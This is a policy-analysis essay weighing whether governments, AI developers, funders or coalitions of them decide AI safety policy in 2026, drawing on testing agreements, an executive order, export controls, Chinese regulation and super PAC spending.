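The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models for national security risks. It reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under President Biden, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

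By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the evaluators a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, to show what the model could do if a user got past those safeguards.

Some officials considered a larger role for government. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI systems that federal, state and local governments use. Technology companies broadly supported testing, and they got a voluntary arrangement in which they still decide when to release a model.

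Both sides wanted some form of testing, so the agreements are weak evidence of which side had more power. They may matter more for building the government's capacity to evaluate models. An agency that has run 40 evaluations depends less on developers' own descriptions of their models. This reduces developers' information advantage, which the case that developers decide relies on.

### From a licensing idea to a voluntary order

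In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and limited access to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, urgently called in leading financial executives to discuss the model, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*.

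The White House first considered something close to licensing. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which developers would have to prove new models safe before releasing them to the public, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Two weeks later, the draft awaiting President Trump's signature called only for voluntary early access to developers' new models, for up to 90 days. Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before the ceremony. On June 2 he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days.

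The companies disagreed about the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, spoke with Trump shortly before he called off the signing. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order. Anthropic welcomed the version Trump later signed.

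BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, notes that some in the industry had wanted a window of 14 days. Shortening the window from 90 days to 14 would have cut 76 days, and they got 60 of those, or 79 percent. But Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won the delay, but "he lost the war." Cooksey thought the government had kept what mattered, because officials still set the standard for which models the order covers and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final determination.

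CSIS concluded the opposite, that leading technology executives have astonishing sway over the executive branch. The two judgments differ mainly because Cooksey compared the signed order with the May draft, which was little different, while CSIS also looked back to Hassett's comparison with drug approval. The order kept almost nothing of that idea.

Whether this was state autonomy depends on why Trump objected. One of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation." If so, he acted much like the governor in the example and needed no persuading. But WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that he approved the 30-day version because he felt it had enough industry buy-in. If that is right, his preference depended partly on what companies would accept.

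WIRED also credited Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving the order over Sacks's initial resistance. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever. The order may have depended on both the officials' persistence and the division within the industry.

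### The directive on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the order, the government used compulsion against Anthropic, which had just released Fable 5 to the public. On June 11, Amazon sent administration officials a report on how its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Officials first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Politico reporting relayed in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's*.

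Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued the bypass was simple and other available models could do the same things. The argument failed, and on June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access Fable or Mythos. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

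Anthropic complied but objected publicly, saying that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department based the letter on a 2018 export control law and on rules against sending technology to foreign military intelligence. Between 2009 and 2014, the department had issued three advisory opinions treating remote use of software as outside export controls. Officials didn't wait for a pending bill in Congress that would have granted the authority they assumed in the letter, and one of Anthropic's customers sued.

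On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos. DW reported that he lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government.

This is the clearest example of state autonomy in the federal record, because officials acted against the stated wishes of a leading developer and made it bear the cost. But Amazon also had influence by the counterfactual standard, since officials might not have acted that week without its report. Still, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, could not have forced the models off the market, and officials had their own reasons to worry. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's*, listed concerns about unauthorized Chinese access among the reported causes.

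### The September accord

The White House Accord returned to voluntary promises. Trump encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, and the text left room for later regulation, according to AP. AI executives had said governments could play a crucial part in supervising development, but it was unclear how much oversight the executives would accept. The companies were willing to sign, and AP does not mention officials giving up a stricter draft, so the accord provides little evidence of who had influence.

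The Super Intelligence Force's later deadline for hiring auditors is a better test. It turned an open-ended promise into a demand with a fixed date, without any new law. If a company loses contracts or has a release delayed because it missed the deadline, officials will have shown that they can enforce a safety measure that isn't required by law.

Of these four federal measures, three were voluntary and the compulsory one lasted 18 days. A president who dislikes regulation may have got the light rules he wanted, which would fit the view that governments decide. But if any weak rule counts as a government success, that view is almost impossible to refute. A case where officials and a powerful company plainly wanted different things is a better test.

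### Chip exports to China

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit China's military and its ability to train frontier models. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, wants to sell more of them there. Export controls are broader than most AI safety measures, but they cost a company money, which makes it easier to see whether the government or the company prevailed.

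Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied him for months. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Also that year, with White House support, Nvidia got Congress to strip the Gain AI Act from the annual defense bill. The act would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones.

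A January 2026 rule then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the conditions the administration attached. Exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, and chips bound for customers abroad were subject to a 25 percent import tariff.

By May 11 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

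The administration tightened the rules on November 16, 2026. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in data centers outside China. These rentals supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The new rule requires a license when a data center would give a Chinese company access to computing power equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. It also adds controls on shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

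The Commerce Department issued this rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Security and finance officials had apparently taken over policy from the department that approved the H200 licenses.

A scandal makes the timing harder to interpret. Huang admitted in early November to an affair with a former executive at a Nvidia customer, whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its board. The president was thus helping Nvidia's chief executive while his own officials restricted what Nvidia's customers could do with its chips.

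Congress went further, and Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 4, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the year-end defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. Eastland describes a block of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban.

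The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since announced that it will make some overseas customers use its own tracking software. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Its sponsors replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement that companies get a US license.

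Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The White House had supplied language for the Overwatch Act without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Because the bills are in this package, Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop them.

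Nvidia got one chip bill removed from the defense package, but within a year lawmakers had added three. The company still had plenty of money and access to the president. The change came from officials, who had new political reasons to act and more freedom to do so. The reversal was limited, though, because Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips and so already favored the Overwatch Act's main ban. Congress has not yet shown that it can impose chip controls that both Nvidia and the president oppose.

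### What China required and what it gave up

China should be an easy case for the view that governments decide, since its companies can't openly campaign against the ruling party. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. That July, it and six other agencies issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

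The regulators loosened the rules between the draft and the final version. The draft required developers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, but the final rules require only effective measures to improve the data. The regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it produced forbidden content, and they exempted companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

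They did not soften the political requirements. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values," and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These duties show where the party-state would not compromise, though they mainly concern political control rather than the large-scale harms that American safety measures address.

Companies had some part in the concessions. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes how academics, think tanks and technology companies debate a rule before and after regulators draft it. The state also had its own reason to give way. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese regulators have been strategically lenient because the government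 wants its AI industry to grow. Even a state that can overrule any company may choose not to, for much the same reasons that Lindblom gave for market democracies.

### Which officials decide

The government was rarely a single actor in these American episodes. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), relaying Politico, describes three camps. Sacks wanted light regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos, mainly to keep them from China. Wiles and Bessent favored the voluntary framework that eventually prevailed. Because officials wanted such different things, an observer could find one who favored almost any outcome.

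Tsebelis's theory predicts that policy changes more slowly when more people or institutions must agree to it. An executive order needs only the president's agreement, so policy can change as soon as he changes his mind. A statute needs the agreement of both houses of Congress and usually the president, so it should change slowly. That matches 2026 well. The White House dropped an order, revived it, took two models off the market and put them back within six weeks, while Congress worked on frontier AI bills all year without passing one.

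The order also bypassed the usual review by other agencies, according to TechCentral.ie. That made it harder to block before it reached Trump's desk, but it also left fewer people with a stake in defending it when Sacks called.

Divisions among officials weaken the government view more when outsiders can exploit them. Semafor reported that Musk and others succeeded in May because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. If companies can determine which official wins by choosing whom to approach, legal authority explains less than it seems to. The June directive supports the government view, since Anthropic argued with several senior officials for a day and found no one able or willing to stop it.

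### What should happen if officials decide

If governments decide, the costly measures that get adopted should be those that match the government's own priorities. Duties that serve national security or competition with China should be adopted despite companies' objections, while duties that no powerful official wants, such as a new right to sue developers, should stall even when the industry is divided. The best evidence for this view would be a general rule that officials imposed despite the joint opposition of the leading developers. If officials with clear authority and a stated wish to act repeatedly backed down when companies complained, that would count against it.

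Policy should also change when officials change, even if the companies' positions don't. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump keeps his veto. The model therefore predicts new statutes about as strict as he will accept, with any stricter measures attached to bills he would be unwilling to veto. If the new majority settles for what the developers had already offered when Trump would have accepted stricter rules, the companies will seem to have had more influence than the veto.

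Enforcement should depend on what an agency can do. The Commerce Department, with its export licensing powers and its own evaluators, should act more often and more forcefully than a state attorney general with no technical staff, even where enforcement costs developers a lot.

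## The case that funders decide

Officials can adopt a safety measure only if someone has worked it out in enough detail to put in a bill, and only people who win elections can vote on that bill. Policy work and election campaigns both cost money. The case that funders decide is that the people who pay for them settle much of the outcome before developers lobby or a governor threatens a veto.

Philanthropists have mostly paid for expertise, while investors and executives with a stake in AI companies have mostly paid for election campaigns. The evidence for these two kinds of influence is quite different.

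### From grant to policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon found that specialists often develop proposals for years before anyone in power wants them. When a crisis or an election suddenly creates demand, officials take what is ready because they have no time to design something new. A funder who supports the specialists before then may therefore have some influence over which proposals officials can choose from.

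By the time ChatGPT created that demand in late 2022, Open Philanthropy had been funding AI policy work for years. The organization, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its published grants include $55 million in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and more than $5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes Politico as reporting that in spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million to research risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity.

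RAND provides the most direct link between a grant and a rule. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. However, RAND gets most of its money from the federal government and has advised it on security since the 1940s, so the White House might well have consulted RAND without the grant.

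CSET's researchers argued for restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment before the Commerce Department imposed broad controls in October 2022. But American officials had been pressing the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced machines since at least 2019. The research probably had more effect on which equipment officials restricted than on whether they acted.

Other grants helped build the groups that write bills. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying affiliate was a sponsor of SB 1047, which in California means it proposed the bill and helped draft it. Funders also paid for outside evaluators before any law required developers to use them. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can act on their own, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Legislators can more easily propose mandatory audits when someone already knows how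 to evaluate a model.

Some philanthropists have different priorities from Open Philanthropy's. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a program covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. Two of SB 53's three sponsors have ties to this other part of philanthropy. Economic Security California Action belongs to an organization best known for campaigning for guaranteed income and against monopolies, and Encode has received money from Omidyar. Open Philanthropy's grant record alone would give a misleading picture of who backed the bill.

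Funders can also affect policy by declining to support a measure. Holly Elmore, an activist who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has argued that many institutions in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with AI companies. (Open Philanthropy is the movement's largest funder.) If Elmore is right, a measure could be missing from legislation partly because the funders most worried about AI didn't want to fund campaigns for it. But a pause would also face opposition from developers and the president, so its absence is weak evidence of funders' influence.

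### The dispute over funded fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and helps place them in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks for one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, added $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

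In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. *Catalogue of Politico Reports and Other Cited Articles* lists the series that began with this report. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies immediately (Fortune, 2023). They also objected to the funder's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

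The program's defenders reply that Congress needs the help. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's profile recalls that policymakers struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy, and describes Horizon as an attempt to avoid repeating that with AI. Outside funding for congressional staff isn't new, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship program for scientists in Congress since 1973. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for potential donors, reports that every fellow who completed the program stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge presents this as a success, but critics could take it as a sign of how long the funder's influence lasts.

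A fellow could affect policy without changing a senator's mind. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help their existing allies in the legislature do more. A senator who is mildly interested in AI risk but has nobody to work on it may introduce a bill once the office gets an expert for free. The office would then have less time for other AI issues, which supports the critics' concern about attention.

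The reporting established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not which provisions they changed. In the following years Congress passed no broad law on either long-term risks or immediate harms, so there is little sign that one displaced the other. A better test would compare the bills that offices introduced before and after a fellow arrived with those of similar offices that never had one.

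### Safety funders lost many fights

The groups that philanthropists fund often lose, which is hard to explain if philanthropists decide. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) reviewed two years of safety advocacy and found mostly defeats and insecure gains. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Biden's executive order was in danger. The EU's AI Act had passed but was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. Leicht thought the government institutes that test AI models were the main success, because setting them up provoked much less opposition than binding rules did.

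Leicht's explanation, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, was that politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it and often accepted their policy advice too. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly before his government founded an AI safety institute and held the first AI safety summit. Later, politicians felt they understood AI well enough, and they could easily look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Safety advocates then needed voters who cared strongly about the issue or a party that had adopted it, and Leicht thought they had neither.

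This suggests that philanthropic money was most effective while officials lacked information, and became much less effective once they had to choose between opposing interests. Leicht's pessimism about state legislation has proved less accurate, since California, New York and Illinois all passed laws after SB 1047 failed.

Supporters of the funder view can answer that philanthropists lost the fights over adoption but still determined what the fights were about. SB 1047 partly supports this answer. A philanthropically funded group helped write the strict bill, and the legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. If funders get credit whenever legislators discuss their ideas, even when those ideas fail, then no defeat could count against the view.

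### What the super PACs paid for

Investors tried to influence who was elected to Congress through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts in federal elections. Their model was Fairshake, which was funded by cryptocurrency companies and spent more than $133 million in the 2024 election cycle on ads that never mentioned crypto, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026).

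The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, with venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman among its main donors. It wants a light national framework for AI, and its affiliated nonprofit has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* (2026). Its ads would discuss subjects such as the economy and immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A candidate who wins with such ads has reason to be grateful to the donors without having a mandate from voters on AI.

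Public First, which supports stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. By September its nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. Some of the other donors are anonymous.

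NDTV Profit (2026) carried Bloomberg's figures from the days after the November election:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races uncalled |
| Win rate | 59 percent | 85 percent |

Public First reported its own total, and both totals predate the final campaign finance reports. Federal Election Commission filings show less direct spending on congressional races. Sledge counted $50.7 million spent by the two networks in the primaries. By October 26 they had spent another $8.5 million on general elections, according to HR NEWS (2026), which drew on the same analysis. The difference between the totals and the filings probably includes late spending, state races, transfers to other committees and ads by affiliated nonprofits.

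### Why win rates don't measure influence

Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway.

Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. It should expect about 43 wins even if its ads have no effect. Suppose another network backs 17 candidates who would each have a 40 percent chance without its help. About seven of them would be expected to win without its spending. If the spending raises that to 10, the network has added three members of Congress, even though its win rate is only 59 percent. These odds are invented, but they show that the real results are equally compatible with Leading the Future having changed no seats and Public First several, and with the reverse.

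Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, calls the safe-seat approach a "back the winners" strategy. She reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that 82 percent of the candidates one crypto advocacy group endorsed in 2024 already had at least a 75 percent chance of winning. Success rates also depend on whether one counts seats or money. According to White's *Election results*, crypto and AI super PACs achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but 28 percent of their money went to the losing side because they lost some of the most expensive races.

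A low win rate can mislead too. Elon Musk gave $486 million in the same cycle, and only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). He backed Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so most of them might also have lost without his help. Similarly, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a normally safe state for her party.

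A better estimate would compare candidates who received a network's money with similar candidates who didn't, using forecasts made before the spending began. But networks choose whom to support, often using private polls, so candidates who look similar to a researcher may still differ in ways the donors knew about.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of a candidate, so it doesn't appear in the network's win rate. The network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. According to HR NEWS, the network spent about $8.2 million against him, while Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him. (Bloomberg puts Public First's spending at $15 million.) Together, these sums were about two-fifths of everything the two networks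 spent on primaries.

Bores lost on June 23, 2026, even though the AI network backing him had outspent the other. With 85 percent of the votes counted, he had 35 percent and Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had 39.1 percent.

This is weaker evidence that money didn't decide the race than it seems, because the AI networks weren't the only outside spenders. A super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's attacks, that put about $18 million on the winning side, more than Public First spent. Lasher also had the endorsements of Governor Kathy Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. With so many influences and a four-point margin, the result can't show what any one of them contributed.

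The attacks may even have helped Bores. Sledge reports that many observers thought they let him run as an opponent of the AI industry, and Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. But Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about deterring other legislators. If a state senator saw what happened to Bores and decided not to introduce a similar bill, the spending would have had an effect that election results don't show.

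The race also cost the network donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, later said he wouldn't give again.

### Does money follow positions?

Donors usually support politicians who already agree with them, so a politician who votes the way a donor wanted might have done so without the donation. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of political action committees' donations and congressional votes. In about three-quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. But those studies covered donations with legal limits, and super PACs can spend millions on one race.

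The objection applies to Public First's best-known winners. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI law, so the network didn't give either of them his views. But if Public First's help got Wiener or Rutinel elected, it still affected policy by putting someone who already agreed with it in Congress. The objection therefore weakens the claim that donors buy votes much more than the claim that they help decide who gets elected to Congress.

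Donors don't always get what they want from the winners they backed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds's successful run for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. The crypto industry spent more than any other in the cycle, yet the Senate voted 49–50 against advancing its main bill in September, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* (2026).

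Donors may still get access. In a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the request revealed that the attendees were donors. Access is more useful for stopping bills than for passing them, because so many people can block a federal bill. If donations do bring access, Leading the Future could get good value from modest donations to dozens of safe incumbents, even if it never changed an election result.

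### What the view predicts

If philanthropists decide, a measure should reach legislation only after one of them has paid for work on it, and the agenda should shift within a few years of a change in grants. A demanding measure that legislators devised and passed with little help from funded groups would count against this view. So would a long period in which funders spent heavily on an idea, such as licensing, and no serious bill included it.

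If campaign donors decide, the members they helped elect should vote differently in 2027 from members of the same party in similar districts who got no help. Votes on contested measures, such as overriding state laws, will be the best test. If Leading the Future's 41 winners split the same way as comparable members, its spending had little effect on their votes. State legislators should also have become less willing to sponsor strict bills after the Bores primary, particularly if they hoped to run for Congress.

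Many of these predictions also follow from the view that developers decide, because Brockman helps run OpenAI and Anthropic is a developer. The clearest tests will come when funders and developers want different things. If OpenAI accepts a federal rule that Andreessen and Horowitz oppose, and the rule fails because members of Congress fear the investors' money, that would be strong evidence that funders decide. If the rule passes anyway, the developer's position will have mattered more than the investors' money.

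## The case for a stable coalition of developers, agencies and funders

On the coalition view, developers, agencies and funders govern together because each has something the others need. Developers can't make a rule binding on their competitors, agencies struggle to test models that companies won't share, and funders can neither pass laws nor train frontier models. Anyone who studies just one group will therefore find that it has a lot of influence but often fails to get its way.

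This view is correct only if the same members work together for years and across many issues. Political scientists have described three kinds of lasting alliance, which differ mainly in what holds the members together.

### The iron triangle

An iron triangle joins a regulated industry, the legislative committees that oversee it and the agency that regulates it. Mitnick's *Iron Triangles* explains the incentives. The industry employs voters and gives campaign money, so legislators from its districts seek seats on the relevant committee and listen to its requests. The committee influences the agency's budget and judges the agency partly by how much the industry complains. Agency officials rely on the industry for technical information and often for their next job. In 1970 Robert Fellmeth and his associates found that, of the last eleven commissioners to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission,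 nine had gone to work in the transport industry or as lawyers representing it, and two had retired.

The journalist Douglass Cater called such alliances "subgovernments" in 1964, and observed that each resists being overridden.

The triangle fits AI poorly because it has no place for funders. In Mitnick's history, outside groups helped break up triangles. From the early 1970s, Ralph Nader's organizations and similar groups gave legislators and agencies an alternative source of information about industry. Courts also began to examine the substance of agencies' decisions, and presidents occasionally stepped in. Mitnick calls the result a "jelly hexagon", in which the industry can no longer count on winning. Philanthropically funded AI safety groups resemble Nader's organizations, so proponents of the coalition view have to explain why these groups would join the industry instead of opposing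 it.

### The advocacy coalition

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s for policy disputes with conflicting goals and contested technical evidence. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, a chapter written with Christopher Weible, divides people's beliefs into three levels:

- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far governments should restrain markets. They form early in life and hardly ever change.
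- Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole policy field. In AI, one would be whether advanced models pose a catastrophic risk that justifies regulation.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as whether developers should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days. New evidence can change these more easily.

An advocacy coalition consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a meaningful degree. Members can include legislators, agency officials, researchers, leaders of interest groups and even judges. Most policy fields have between two and five coalitions, and researchers using the framework follow them for a decade or more. Members stay partly because they tend to see their opponents as more powerful and malicious than they are, a tendency Sabatier calls the "devil shift". Major policy change usually needs a shock, such as a disaster or a change of government,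 though it can also come from an agreement negotiated between rivals.

Edella Schlager objected that people with the same beliefs don't necessarily work together. Weible tested this by asking participants in a dispute over protected marine areas in California whom they sought to coordinate with. Their answers grouped them into clusters that largely matched their beliefs. A similar survey of people working on AI policy would be the most direct test of whether they form coalitions.

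### The urban regime

Clarence Stone's *Regime Politics* (1989) studied how Atlanta was governed in the decades after the Second World War. Stone uses "regime" to mean an informal, lasting arrangement through which public bodies and private interests make and carry out decisions together. City hall had legal authority and access to federal money for rebuilding the city center, while business leaders had capital and organization. They formed a coalition with middle-class African Americans. According to Smith's *Urban Regime Theory*, the coalition survived the election of the city's first Black mayor, Maynard Jackson, in the 1970s.

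In *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, Stone (1993) argues that winning an election doesn't by itself give a mayor the capacity to govern. He distinguishes "power over", making others comply, from "power to", the ability to get something done. A coalition with power to act can outlast disagreements because outsiders miss out on what it produces. Its members also learn which goals are achievable and come to prefer them.

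This explains both what a regime does and what it neglects. Redevelopment in New Haven displaced about a fifth of the city's population and met substantial opposition. But a few well-resourced organizations could carry it out, and it produced jobs and contracts to share. Educational reform offered fewer such rewards. Atlanta rebuilt its center but had the second-highest poverty rate of any American city, after Newark, according to a summary of Stone's book at Powell's. *The Atlanta Experience Re-examined* (Stone, 2001) found signs that the coalition was losing its ability to act.

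| | Iron triangle | Advocacy coalition | Urban regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | An industry, its oversight committees and its regulator | Anyone in the field who shares core beliefs and coordinates | Public bodies and private groups with complementary resources |
| What holds them together | Votes, budgets, information and jobs | Shared beliefs | The ability to do things together that none could do alone |
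| Organized opposition | Weak while the triangle lasts | Normal, from at least one rival coalition | Possible, but outsiders lose access to benefits |
| What can end it | New groups, courts or the president | A shock, or a change in core beliefs | The loss of a resource the partners relied on |

The claim that developers, agencies and funders govern together is closest to Stone's theory, because that theory doesn't require them to agree about how dangerous AI is. But Smith warns that scholars weakened the theory by applying the word "regime" to any group that cooperated, even on a single project. So a few meetings between a company, an official and a grantmaker don't count as a regime.

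### How the exchange works in AI

The federal testing agreements show how the exchange could work. A developer has an unreleased model and knows how it was built. The government has information about weapons and cyberattacks that the developer can't easily get, and it has the authority to help or hinder the company. Philanthropists have paid for evaluation groups and researchers, so people outside the companies know how to test a model.

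The developer gives the agency early access to the model. In return, the developer learns about dangerous capabilities and can tell customers and legislators that the government has tested its product. The agency gains expertise without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The funder sees the government take up a kind of work that the funder has supported for years. The next agreement is easier to reach because the partners already know each other and have a procedure to follow.

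Published safety frameworks involve a similar exchange. Developers write them, funded researchers compare and criticize them, and officials make publication compulsory. Developers still make most of the decisions about how to manage risk, and the researchers and officials get a public document they can hold developers to.

The exchange favors measures that leave every necessary partner better off, even if another measure would do more good in total. In an invented example, a testing agreement is worth 3 points to developers, 4 to the agency and 2 to funders, for a total of 9. Licensing is worth −6 to developers, 10 to the agency and 8 to funders, for a total of 12. The partners will settle for testing if the agency needs the developers' cooperation and can't compensate them for their loss, but the agency has no reason to settle if it can impose licensing. The argument for a stable coalition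 therefore depends on whether the government's authority is enough on its own.

The export controls on Anthropic suggest that the government can sometimes impose its decisions on a developer. But officials lifted the controls after the company promised to cooperate, so they apparently still wanted something they couldn't easily get by order. In Stone's terms, the Commerce Department had power over Anthropic's releases but less power to find the flaws itself.

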